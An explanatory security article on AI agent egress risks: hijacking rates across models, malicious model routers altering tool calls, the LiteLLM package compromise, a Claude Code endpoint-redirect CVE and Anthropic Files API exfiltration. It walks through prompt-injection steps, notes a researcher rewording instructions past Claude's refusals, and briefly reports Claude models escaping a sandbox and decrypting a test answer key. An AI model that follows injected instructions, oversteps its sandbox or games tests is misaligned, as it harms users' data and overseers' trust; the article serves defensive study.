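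Switching to a local model can make a successful attack more likely. A cloud provider may run extra checks around its model, while someone who downloads a model has to supply their own. The downloaded model may also be easier to hijack, and researchers have begun to measure this.

### How much models differ in resisting hijacking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more susceptible to agent hijacking than leading US models. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

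CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gives a more mixed picture. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, to be probably the most capable one at its release. The testers placed it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, then hid attacks in that material. They used 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, they used a separate set of cases to pick the most effective attack before running the real test.

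None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, running it five times on one malicious task. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed US models. The second test better indicates how the model would hold up against a determined attacker, although it covered only one task.

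CAISI's setup is useful for judging the local row of NVIDIA's table because it resembles what a self-hosting user would get. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers without additional safeguards, but tested the US models with the safeguards in their public versions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the models, and some of the gap may come from the US companies' safeguards.

A much larger test used human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

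Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The coauthors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the competition hid the models' names from participants, which makes deliberate favoritism less likely.

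Even a low attack success rate can add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per attempt. Over 15 attempts, 0.5% becomes about 7% and 8.5% becomes about 74%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and reuse what works. The calculation still shows why an assistant that reads incoming email all day needs other protections besides a model with a low failure rate.

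After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen worked against Opus. An attacker who finds an attack that works against a strong model can therefore often use it on weaker ones.

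A model's capability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the same observation and recommends comparative testing to help users choose a model for agents.

Newer models show an even wider range, though on a different measure. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests in early December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher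 Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers a November competition with 24 models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was again the easiest to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Gray Swan's competitions include attempts to make models produce forbidden content, so these figures may not measure hijacking alone. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its own model's poor result is some reassurance that the partnership did not bias the scores in its favor.

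Even the models with the best results are still vulnerable to attack. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark to have successfully attacked the model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure, but both tests found that the model can fail.

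NVIDIA rates the company that runs a model, so its ratings do not reflect these differences. Google has one rating for all its models, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks they had collected, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. NVIDIA Endpoints may handle prompts responsibly while serving a model that is easy to hijack. A user who runs Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at home gets the privacy of self-hosting, but the model is still vulnerable to injected instructions.

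Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that people who host an open-weight model themselves need to know that it behaves reasonably by default. For the developer in the example, that means checking hijacking results before choosing a model for Ollama. A local model with a 94.3% failure rate would make every allowed host more dangerous, which is a good reason to use the Restricted tier and remove baseline hosts the task does not need.

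## Model routers and redirected endpoints

NVIDIA rates custom endpoints "Varies" because trust in them depends on the proxy or gateway behind the address. That gateway is often a model router, also called a relay. A router accepts model requests in a common format, usually OpenAI's, forwards them to a model provider and returns the answers. Some companies run a router for their own staff, and others buy access from large services such as OpenRouter or from small resellers.

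People use model routers for ordinary reasons. A single key gives access to many companies' models, the router can switch providers when one fails, and some routers charge less than the provider. Routers also serve people in regions where a provider does not sell directly.

### Why a router can read and change everything

Encryption does not hide the traffic from a router, because the user has entered the router's address as the model endpoint. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router therefore holds the prompts, tool outputs and model's answers in plain text. An egress proxy with request-level control decrypts traffic in much the same way, but the user or their employer usually runs that proxy, whereas a stranger may run the router.

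The router also receives any credentials that appear in the traffic, such as a cloud password in a configuration file the agent opens. A credential broker protects only the credentials it holds, not those in files the agent can read.

A request may pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) recounts an example from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), a study of this market. A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller pools keys from another company, which sends its requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four can read everything, but the developer chose only the reseller, and an allowlist would contain only the reseller's host.

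A dishonest router can alter an agent's tool calls as well as read them. A tool call reaches the agent as structured text, and the router can change the command in it while leaving the model's explanation unchanged. It can also replace a software package's name with a similar one that an attacker has registered, so that the agent downloads the attacker's package from the usual registry. NemoClaw's package presets limit which registries an agent can reach, not which packages it installs, so they would not block the download.

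Even a model that ignored every hidden instruction would offer no protection, because the router changes the answer after the model has written it.

Liu and colleagues used a malicious proxy they had built to send altered tool calls to OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. According to Crosley, none of the four checked whether the response matched what the provider had sent. Nearly all the altered calls arrived in a form the agent program accepted, although a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have blocked the command. An agent's built-in automatic review may not help. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the review requests passed through the same router.

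### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from online shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's description of the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox and executed every tool call that came back, while monitoring for unexpected connections and file changes. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers, including keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and waited to see whether anyone used them.

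| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval in a Rust or Go project. A short trial would have missed both, and other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

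The count of stolen credentials is probably also too low. The researchers could detect a theft only if someone used the credential, so they would have missed keys that a router stored for later use.

These rates apply to only part of the market. Most of the routers tested came from Chinese-language sources, and most of the free ones were based on two open-source templates. The study did not test OpenRouter or companies' internal gateways, so its results are no reason to assume that 2% of those are malicious.

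An honest operator's router can also pass traffic to a dishonest one without the operator knowing. To test this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The team gained access to 440 Codex sessions and 99 credentials belonging to strangers. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was running commands without asking the user, so the user would not have been prompted to approve an altered command.

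The researchers then tested three defenses that a user can install without help from the provider or the router. Crosley reports the results, all of which come from synthetic examples:

- **A policy gate** blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But when the attacker knew about the gate and placed the malicious code on an allowed domain, every attack got through.
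- **Anomaly screening** looks for suspicious features in each tool call. It flagged 89% of plain attacks but only about half of those that swapped a package or waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.
- **A local log** of requests and answers prevents nothing, but it can help a user work out afterward what a router saw.

The gate is worth having because it takes little effort to add and stops careless attackers. But like an egress allowlist, it cannot distinguish good content from bad on a permitted host.

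### The LiteLLM compromise

A company can avoid strangers' routers by running its own with a package such as LiteLLM, which is popular and open-source, but it then has to trust the package. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that they were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* add that PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted both by 16:00 UTC.

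Both versions contained malicious code in proxy_server.py, a file in LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody started the gateway.

The code searched the machine for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. On a gateway, environment variables often include the company's keys for its model providers. Willison (2026) lists many more targets, including command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM does not own. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, reports that the code also installed a backdoor.

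LiteLLM believes the breach began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its build process. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages directly to PyPI, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its own public source code. Companies that used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs. Those most at risk installed the latest version of LiteLLM, or used other software that did, while the malicious packages were available.

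Crosley says that Liu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of large-scale tool-call tampering. An attacker who controls a gateway could tamper with tool calls, but LiteLLM's account describes only the theft of secrets.

Default deny would have helped here if the company had applied it to the gateway. An allowlist of the exact model hosts the gateway needs would have blocked models.litellm.cloud, however plausible the name looked in a log. Restricting only the agent's sandbox would not have helped, since the gateway usually runs outside it.

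LiteLLM later fixed a different flaw, listed in the public CVE catalog of security flaws as CVE-2026-84377, which let any authenticated user of a gateway redirect its outgoing model calls. The user could send a request with a setting that named their own server, and the gateway would send the company's provider key there. LiteLLM checked for forbidden settings, but Crosley notes that its list was incomplete and that the check missed settings nested inside other fields. A default-deny check, which accepts only listed settings, would have been safer than this blocklist.

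### How a project could redirect Claude Code

CVE-2026-21852 concerns a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which tells Claude Code where to send its model requests. The setting has legitimate uses, such as directing traffic to a company's gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), dated January 21, describes how an attacker could misuse it:

1. The attacker publishes a code project with a settings file that points ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to the attacker's server.
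2. A developer downloads the project and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the file and sends requests to the attacker's server, which could reveal the developer's Anthropic API key.
4. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the project.

By the time the question appeared, the key might already have leaked. The attack needed no prompt injection and no approved command.

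NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable. Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.0.65, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) states that users with automatic updates had already received the fix. Users who update manually need version 2.0.65 or later.

The main design mistake was letting a stranger's file control where the program sent its traffic before the user had made any decision about the file. An agent program should make no network requests based on a project's settings until the user has accepted the project. Taking the model's address only from the user's or company's own settings would be safer still. A trust prompt that does not show the new address gives the user little information to judge by, and people approve most prompts anyway.

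In NemoClaw, a file like this could not redirect model calls that go through inference.local, because OpenShell applies the operator's choice outside the sandbox. An egress allowlist that covered the whole agent program would also block requests to the attacker's server. A sandbox that covers only the commands the agent runs would not block them, because the agent program itself makes the requests.

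### When a relay supplies a different model

A relay that keeps the address and the key safe can still secretly forward requests to a cheaper model. For an agent, this affects security as well as quality. Dziemian and colleagues found that some models are far easier to hijack than others, so someone who pays for a resistant model could unknowingly receive a vulnerable one.

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer but that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, then compared the scores.

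The test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference between the groups could be chance (*p* = 0.07). But some relays scored far below the official API. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the API answered all of them correctly.

Even a large gap does not prove that the relay used another model, because added instructions or different settings can also lower a score. The most suggestive case was a relay that passed the first round and failed the second, 11 to 18 days later. Some of its answers said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. One would expect this if the relay sent part of its traffic to an older model.

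Passing the test is also weak evidence that a relay has not substituted another model. Wu and colleagues mixed real and substitute answers to see how much substitution their test would miss. The test flagged every simulated relay when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, but only 4% when GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter in place of Astra. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers had used the same substitutes to choose the questions.

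Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. The difference might come from hidden instructions added to the prompt or from a false count. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had turned tools off, which is a good reason for the agent program to enforce its own tool permissions.

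Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers. This is compatible with the earlier study, because if 9 in 428 relays inject code, a random group of 20 relays would contain none that do about 65% of the time. The requests were also harmless, separate questions, which might not trigger a relay that targets longer agent sessions.

### What the remedies leave open

The simplest remedy is to call the provider directly, though this means losing the router's conveniences. A user who needs a router can pin it by fixing its address where no project file or agent can change it and accepting only its known certificate. Pinning prevents redirects like the one in Claude Code, but it only confirms which router the agent has reached. That router can still copy secrets, change answers or pass the request to another company.

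Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses so that a router cannot change a command, or pass off another company's answer as the provider's, without detection. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a one-time number supplied by the user's program. The program would check the signature before running anything. According to Crosley, the researchers compare this to the signatures that mail servers add to email. The researchers knew of no major provider that offered such signatures.

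Signing would not protect secrets in the prompt, because the router reads the prompt before the provider has anything to sign. A router could also add its own instructions to the prompt and return the provider's signed answer to the altered version, unless the signature also covered the request. Routers that translate between companies' formats would need a way to do so without invalidating the signature.

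Tests for substituted models need no cooperation from anyone, but they require access to the official API and must be repeated because relays change. A relay that detects the test questions could send only those to the real model. The tests are useful for choosing a relay or dropping a bad one, but they cannot show whether the command an agent is about to run came from the right model.

Xie and colleagues take another approach with Aegis, a router whose operator cannot read the traffic. It handles prompts and answers in an enclave, an area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. The user's program checks a fingerprint of the enclave's code before sending a prompt. In tests, Aegis blocked attempts to change answers or steal secrets from the traffic, and added only about six milliseconds to a small request.

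Aegis is in principle the most complete of these remedies, because it protects both the request and the answer and needs nothing from the provider. Someone still has to audit the enclave's code, although at 851 lines that is manageable. The operator can also see the size and timing of each piece of an answer, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from these. The main limitation is that the operator has to choose to install Aegis, and a dishonest reseller has no reason to do so unless customers refuse to send prompts without it.

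## Anthropic: when the vendor's own API is on the allowlist

Calling a model provider directly avoids the risks of a relay, but the provider's host usually does more than answer model calls. Anthropic's api.anthropic.com also stores files for any customer with an API key. Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers showed three times that a hijacked agent could use this host to send a user's data to an attacker's account, even though Anthropic's sandboxes allowed connections only to approved hosts.

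### Network levels in Claude Code cloud sessions

Claude Code runs either on the developer's own machine or in a cloud session, which by default uses a virtual machine (VM) that Anthropic manages. A cloud session normally starts from a fresh copy of the project, so it does not contain the other private files and keys on the developer's laptop. Each session runs in an environment, a saved configuration with a single network access level. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels:

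| Level | What a session can reach through its own network |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Trusted (the default) | About 200 listed hosts and wildcard entries |
| Full | Any domain |
| Custom | Domains the user lists, with or without the Trusted list |

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* still named Trusted as the default in September 2026. Anthropic has since merged Trusted and Custom into Limited, so the levels are now None, Limited and Full. Under Limited, the user lists domains and can check "Allow package managers" to add the default list. That box is checked in a new environment, so the default has changed mostly in name. An old Custom environment keeps its own list, but if that list contained a bare asterisk, which matches every host, the environment now opens as Full.

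The default list is much broader than the checkbox suggests. Besides package registries, it includes GitHub and GitLab, several of Anthropic's own hosts, the monitoring service Datadog, and wildcard entries for Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. An entry such as *.amazonaws.com covers every subdomain, including storage that an attacker can rent.

The setting does not control all traffic. Even when it is set to None, Claude Code still connects to the Anthropic API, and Anthropic warns that this may allow data to leave the VM. GitHub traffic uses a separate proxy, and connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

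The least obvious exception is a network secret, a key that Anthropic's proxy adds to requests after they leave the VM. When a user stores a secret for a host, sessions can generally reach that host even if the network level would otherwise block it. This credential broker keeps the key away from the agent but expands the agent's network access in a way that someone who reviewed only the list of allowed domains would miss. Anthropic never attaches these secrets to requests for its own API or for the main public package registries.

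The None setting therefore blocks general internet access, but not all outbound traffic. In the bug-fix example, if the developer chose None, the agent could still read the bug report, push a fix to GitHub and send everything it read to the model, but it could not download packages.

### How the GitHub proxy handles tokens and pushes

The GitHub proxy is another credential broker. Anthropic stores the user's real GitHub credential on its own servers, and git inside the VM has only a short-lived credential for that session. The proxy verifies the short-lived credential and replaces it with the real one.

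Pushing uploads code changes to a branch, which is one line of development in a project. The proxy originally allowed pushes only to the configured branch, as InfoQ (2025) describes, but Anthropic has since changed it to allow pushes to any branch. It rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as a version tag. Anthropic tells users to restrict branches with GitHub's protection rules instead.

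This makes the GitHub settings much more important. If the bug report hijacks the agent and the developer has not protected the main branch, the agent can push malicious code straight to it, even though the real token stays outside the VM. In a project that releases automatically from that branch, the code could reach users before anyone reviews it.

The proxy restricts API requests more tightly, allowing them only for repositories attached to the session and returning a 403 error for any other. It also refuses all GraphQL requests. Refusing them all is simpler to enforce than OpenShell's special GraphQL rules, but it disables some common GitHub commands, including those for managing issues and pull requests.

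Users can weaken these protections without meaning to. If a user sets a GitHub token as an environment variable, the token enters the VM unchanged and any command can read it. In its September documentation, Anthropic also warned that a session can access any repository available to the connected GitHub account, not only those where the user has installed Claude's GitHub app. It recommended restricting the account's access on GitHub.

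### The Files API case

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported the problem in October 2025. Anthropic had recently allowed the code sandbox in claude.ai, its chat product, to make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of hosts, and the first entry was api.anthropic.com. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, on Rehberger's blog, describes an attack in four steps:

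1. The user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. Claude follows the instructions and saves the user's last conversation to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic's Files API, a storage service for customers, using an API key that the attacker has supplied.
4. The file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and the attacker could ask for several. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because the API key in the instructions looked suspicious. Rehberger got past the refusals by reworking the instructions.

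Rehberger disclosed the flaw to Anthropic on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger replied that the default network settings were at fault: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30, Anthropic agreed that such flaws were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error.

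Training the model to refuse is the natural response if the problem is classified as model behavior, but if it is classified as network configuration, the sandbox has to reject the upload whatever the model does. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox allow Claude to communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which is close to what Anthropic later built.

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, in January 2026. The route Rehberger had reported about eleven weeks earlier was still open. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it on a folder of real estate documents. In this test, the user uploaded a Word file that appeared to contain a skill (instructions for a particular kind of task) and asked Cowork to apply it. Hidden text in the file made Cowork upload a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial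 Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account.

Cowork did not ask the user to approve any step. PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objected, reasonably, that this was too much to ask of people who do not program.

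Researchers at Oasis Security then found the same route in ordinary claude.ai chats. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reports that the hidden instructions arrived through a link that filled in the user's prompt. The attack needed no connectors or other add-ons because Claude could already search the user's past conversations. When Oasis published the findings in March, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in the link but was still working on the upload route.

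Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a case in Cowork where "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The case involved a malicious file in the user's workspace and an attacker's API key. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

### Why a correct destination check let the data out

The proxy was supposed to allow api.anthropic.com because Cowork needed it. But a hostname only identifies the company that runs a service, so the proxy couldn't tell from it which customer's account would receive the data. The attacker and the user were both Anthropic customers, so their requests went to the same host.

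Filtering requests by method and path would not have solved the problem either, because uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's account use the same method and path. An operator could block the Files API path, but that would also block legitimate uploads, and the attacker's key would still work on the host's other paths. Rehberger had first considered sending the stolen text to the attacker's account as ordinary chat messages.

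The difference is the credential, so Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's VM that decrypts requests to its API and passes only those carrying the token issued to that VM for that session. A hijacked agent may still be able to upload a file, but the file goes to the user's own account, which the attacker cannot read without gaining access another way.

Anthropic placed this proxy in the VM because its servers could not make the same distinction. The attacker's key was genuine, and to those servers a request from Cowork looked like one from any other customer. The request's origin was visible only inside the VM. However, the agent's code may attack the environment the proxy runs in, so the proxy is probably easier to tamper with than a proxy outside the VM.

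Anthropic notes that the parts it built itself tend to be the weakest. In these products, the mature isolation software worked, but Anthropic's custom allowlist proxy failed. The fix is another custom proxy, so the same caution applies to it.

Cowork has also changed since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run in the cloud by default, and all traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. The sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours. These changes make the proxy a stronger control, but the overview does not specify whether it rejects other customers' API keys. The May account also does not say that Anthropic applied the token check to Claude Code's cloud sessions, where api.anthropic.com is still on the default list, so operators cannot assume that the fix covers every product.

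### An allowlist as a grant of capabilities

After the Files API case, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations, which is how it had thought of its own. Allowing a host allows everything the agent can do through it, so permission to connect to api.anthropic.com had included permission to upload files to anyone's Anthropic account.

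Server-side fetch, another function of api.anthropic.com, lets a client send the server a web address and have it retrieve the page. Suppose a hijacked agent put private text into an address on the attacker's site and asked Anthropic's server to fetch that address. The server would deliver the text to the attacker, but the only request passing through the sandbox's proxy would be the one to api.anthropic.com.

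The session token would not prevent this, because the request would come from the right session and carry the right token. Anthropic's new proxy also blocks the headers that enable server-side fetch, so it applies a separate check to this function:

| Request to api.anthropic.com | Host check only | Host and token | Host, token and headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model call | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
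| File upload with an attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Server-side fetch with the session's token | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Anthropic does not report that anyone used server-side fetch to steal data. But the rule supports Anthropic's broader conclusion, because a check designed for uploads would have missed server-side fetch, a different function of the same host.

Anthropic's products handle web retrieval differently. In Claude Managed Agents, which runs developers' agents in Anthropic's cloud, the search and fetch tools run on Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* explains that these tools follow the developer's list of allowed hosts in the service's "limited" network mode. This prevents the tools from bypassing the list, but the list also applies to the sandbox. If a developer adds a site so that the agent can read it with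 the fetch tool, code in the sandbox can also send data there.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass the egress controls entirely, and recommends turning search off unless the user needs it. Anthropic's current overview, however, states that a permission system enforces the organization's egress settings for web fetch in local sessions, though that passage does not mention search. An administrator who relies on the egress settings should test both tools.

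Treating each host as a set of capabilities requires knowing what the host does, who can open an account there and whether it forwards requests elsewhere. This is manageable for ten hosts, but few users could do it for the roughly 200 entries on Claude Code's default list. For most tasks, using a shorter list is more realistic than reviewing the long one. In the bug-fix example, the developer could clear "Allow package managers" and add only the registry that the project's tests need.

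### The phishing exercise and other evidence

Anthropic argues that limits on the agent's environment should come before attempts to steer the model or supervise each action. Its May account gives several figures that bear on this:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| User approval in Claude Code | Users approved about 93% of permission prompts |
| Sandbox on the user's machine | 84% fewer permission prompts |
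| Claude Opus 4.7's resistance to prompt injection | About 0.1% of single attacks succeeded, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts |
| Auto mode's classifier | Caught about 83% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands |
| Claude Code with a phishing prompt | Sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs |

The phishing result comes from an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of the runs.

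The 24 of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds. Only one employee received the email, and the researcher had presumably written a good prompt. Still, the case shows a limit of defenses that check whether an agent is following its user's wishes, because the user had supplied the malicious instructions that Claude followed. The table's low success rates for prompt injection do not cover this situation.

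Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of reach. This may be slightly too strong, because auto mode's classifier could flag a command that sends cloud credentials to an unfamiliar address, whoever requested it. Anthropic does not say whether auto mode was on during the exercise. Pluto Security cites a 5.7% miss rate for auto mode on synthetic exfiltration attempts, which would be poor protection for credentials that the agent never needed to read.

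An egress allowlist would have blocked this request because the address was not on any list, but the Files API made it possible to send the same credentials to an attacker's account on an allowed host, which the allowlist would not have blocked. The file restriction is therefore the more dependable control.

After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt on Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

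The 93% approval rate for permission prompts does not by itself show that users were careless, since most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Interrupting can stop an agent that has gone off course, but it is little use against an upload that takes a second.

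The sandbox reduces permission prompts by 84%. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and write within the project without asking. The network stays closed by default, and Anthropic's proxy asks the user about each new domain. Fewer prompts might lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic gives no figures on that.

**Model defenses.** The prompt-injection figures are impressive, but the 5–6% success rate after 100 adaptive attempts is more relevant than the 0.1% rate for a single attempt, because attackers can keep trying. Agents can also take "overeager" actions, overstepping without any attacker involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and decrypted the answer key to a test. The auto mode classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, so Anthropic describes it as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

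The company reported these figures about its own products, but several are unflattering, which makes them more credible. They support using environmental limits as a backstop but don't show that such limits are sufficient. In the Files API case, an environmental limit and the model failed at the same time.

### Network defaults across Anthropic's products

Pluto Security examined Managed Agents in April 2026, soon after Anthropic launched it in public beta. By default, an agent had all eight built-in tools, could use them without approval and could connect to any host on the internet. The underlying controls were strong. When Pluto restricted the network, it found no way around the egress proxy, which decrypted and checked all traffic. A vault also kept MCP server credentials out of the sandbox.

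The restricted mode had a surprise, however. Pluto's researchers allowed a single host, api.github.com, and then decoded a token that the sandbox used to identify itself to the proxy. The token listed six more hosts, none of which appeared in the configuration that Anthropic returned to the user:

- **api.anthropic.com**, Anthropic's main API
- **api-staging.anthropic.com**, apparently a test version of that API
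- **artifactory.infra.ant.dev**, apparently an internal store of software packages
- **sentry.io**, an error-tracking service
- **statsig.com** and **statsig.anthropic.com**, probably for switching product features on and off

Pluto accepted that a hosted service needs some connections to its own infrastructure. But a developer could write a one-host allowlist, record it in a security review and still be wrong about what the agent could reach. One of the hidden entries was also the host in the Files API case. Pluto does not report testing whether the proxy would have accepted an upload with a stranger's key.

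Any program in the sandbox could read the token, including one written by a hijacked agent. Such a program could not forge a new token, but it could learn which hosts were open and look for one that would accept stolen data. Pluto suggested a token with no readable information, which would authenticate the sandbox just as well.

Anthropic has since improved its setup instructions. The opening example used unrestricted networking in an older edition but now uses limited networking. The current edition also recommends limited networking unless the agent must reach sites the developer cannot list in advance, and explains the risks of unrestricted networking. But Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* states that environments created through the API still default to unrestricted; those created through Claude Studio default to limited.

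Anthropic's instructions now say that a sandbox in limited mode can reach no hosts unless the developer allows some. They do not mention the six additional hosts, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has removed them or still leaves them out of the description. A developer who needs an exact list for a security review should ask Anthropic or inspect a running sandbox, as Pluto did.

The defaults for Anthropic's main products now differ widely:

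| Product | Default network access for the agent's code |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox on a user's machine | None, with a prompt for each new domain |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | The default list of registries, code hosts and cloud platforms |
| claude.ai on Free, Pro and Max plans | Approved package sources |
| claude.ai and Cowork cloud sessions on Enterprise plans | None |
| Managed Agents through Claude Studio | Limited |
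| Managed Agents through the API | Any host except those on a safety blocklist |

The Team plan is missing from the table because Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* contradicts itself. One passage says network access is off by default for Team organizations and another says it is on for package managers, so a Team account's owner has to check the setting.

The "package managers" option also differs between products. In Managed Agents, it adds 36 hosts, nearly all of them package registries and code-hosting sites. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the option with almost the same name adds the much longer list that includes Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A developer moving between the products could easily assume the two options are equivalent.

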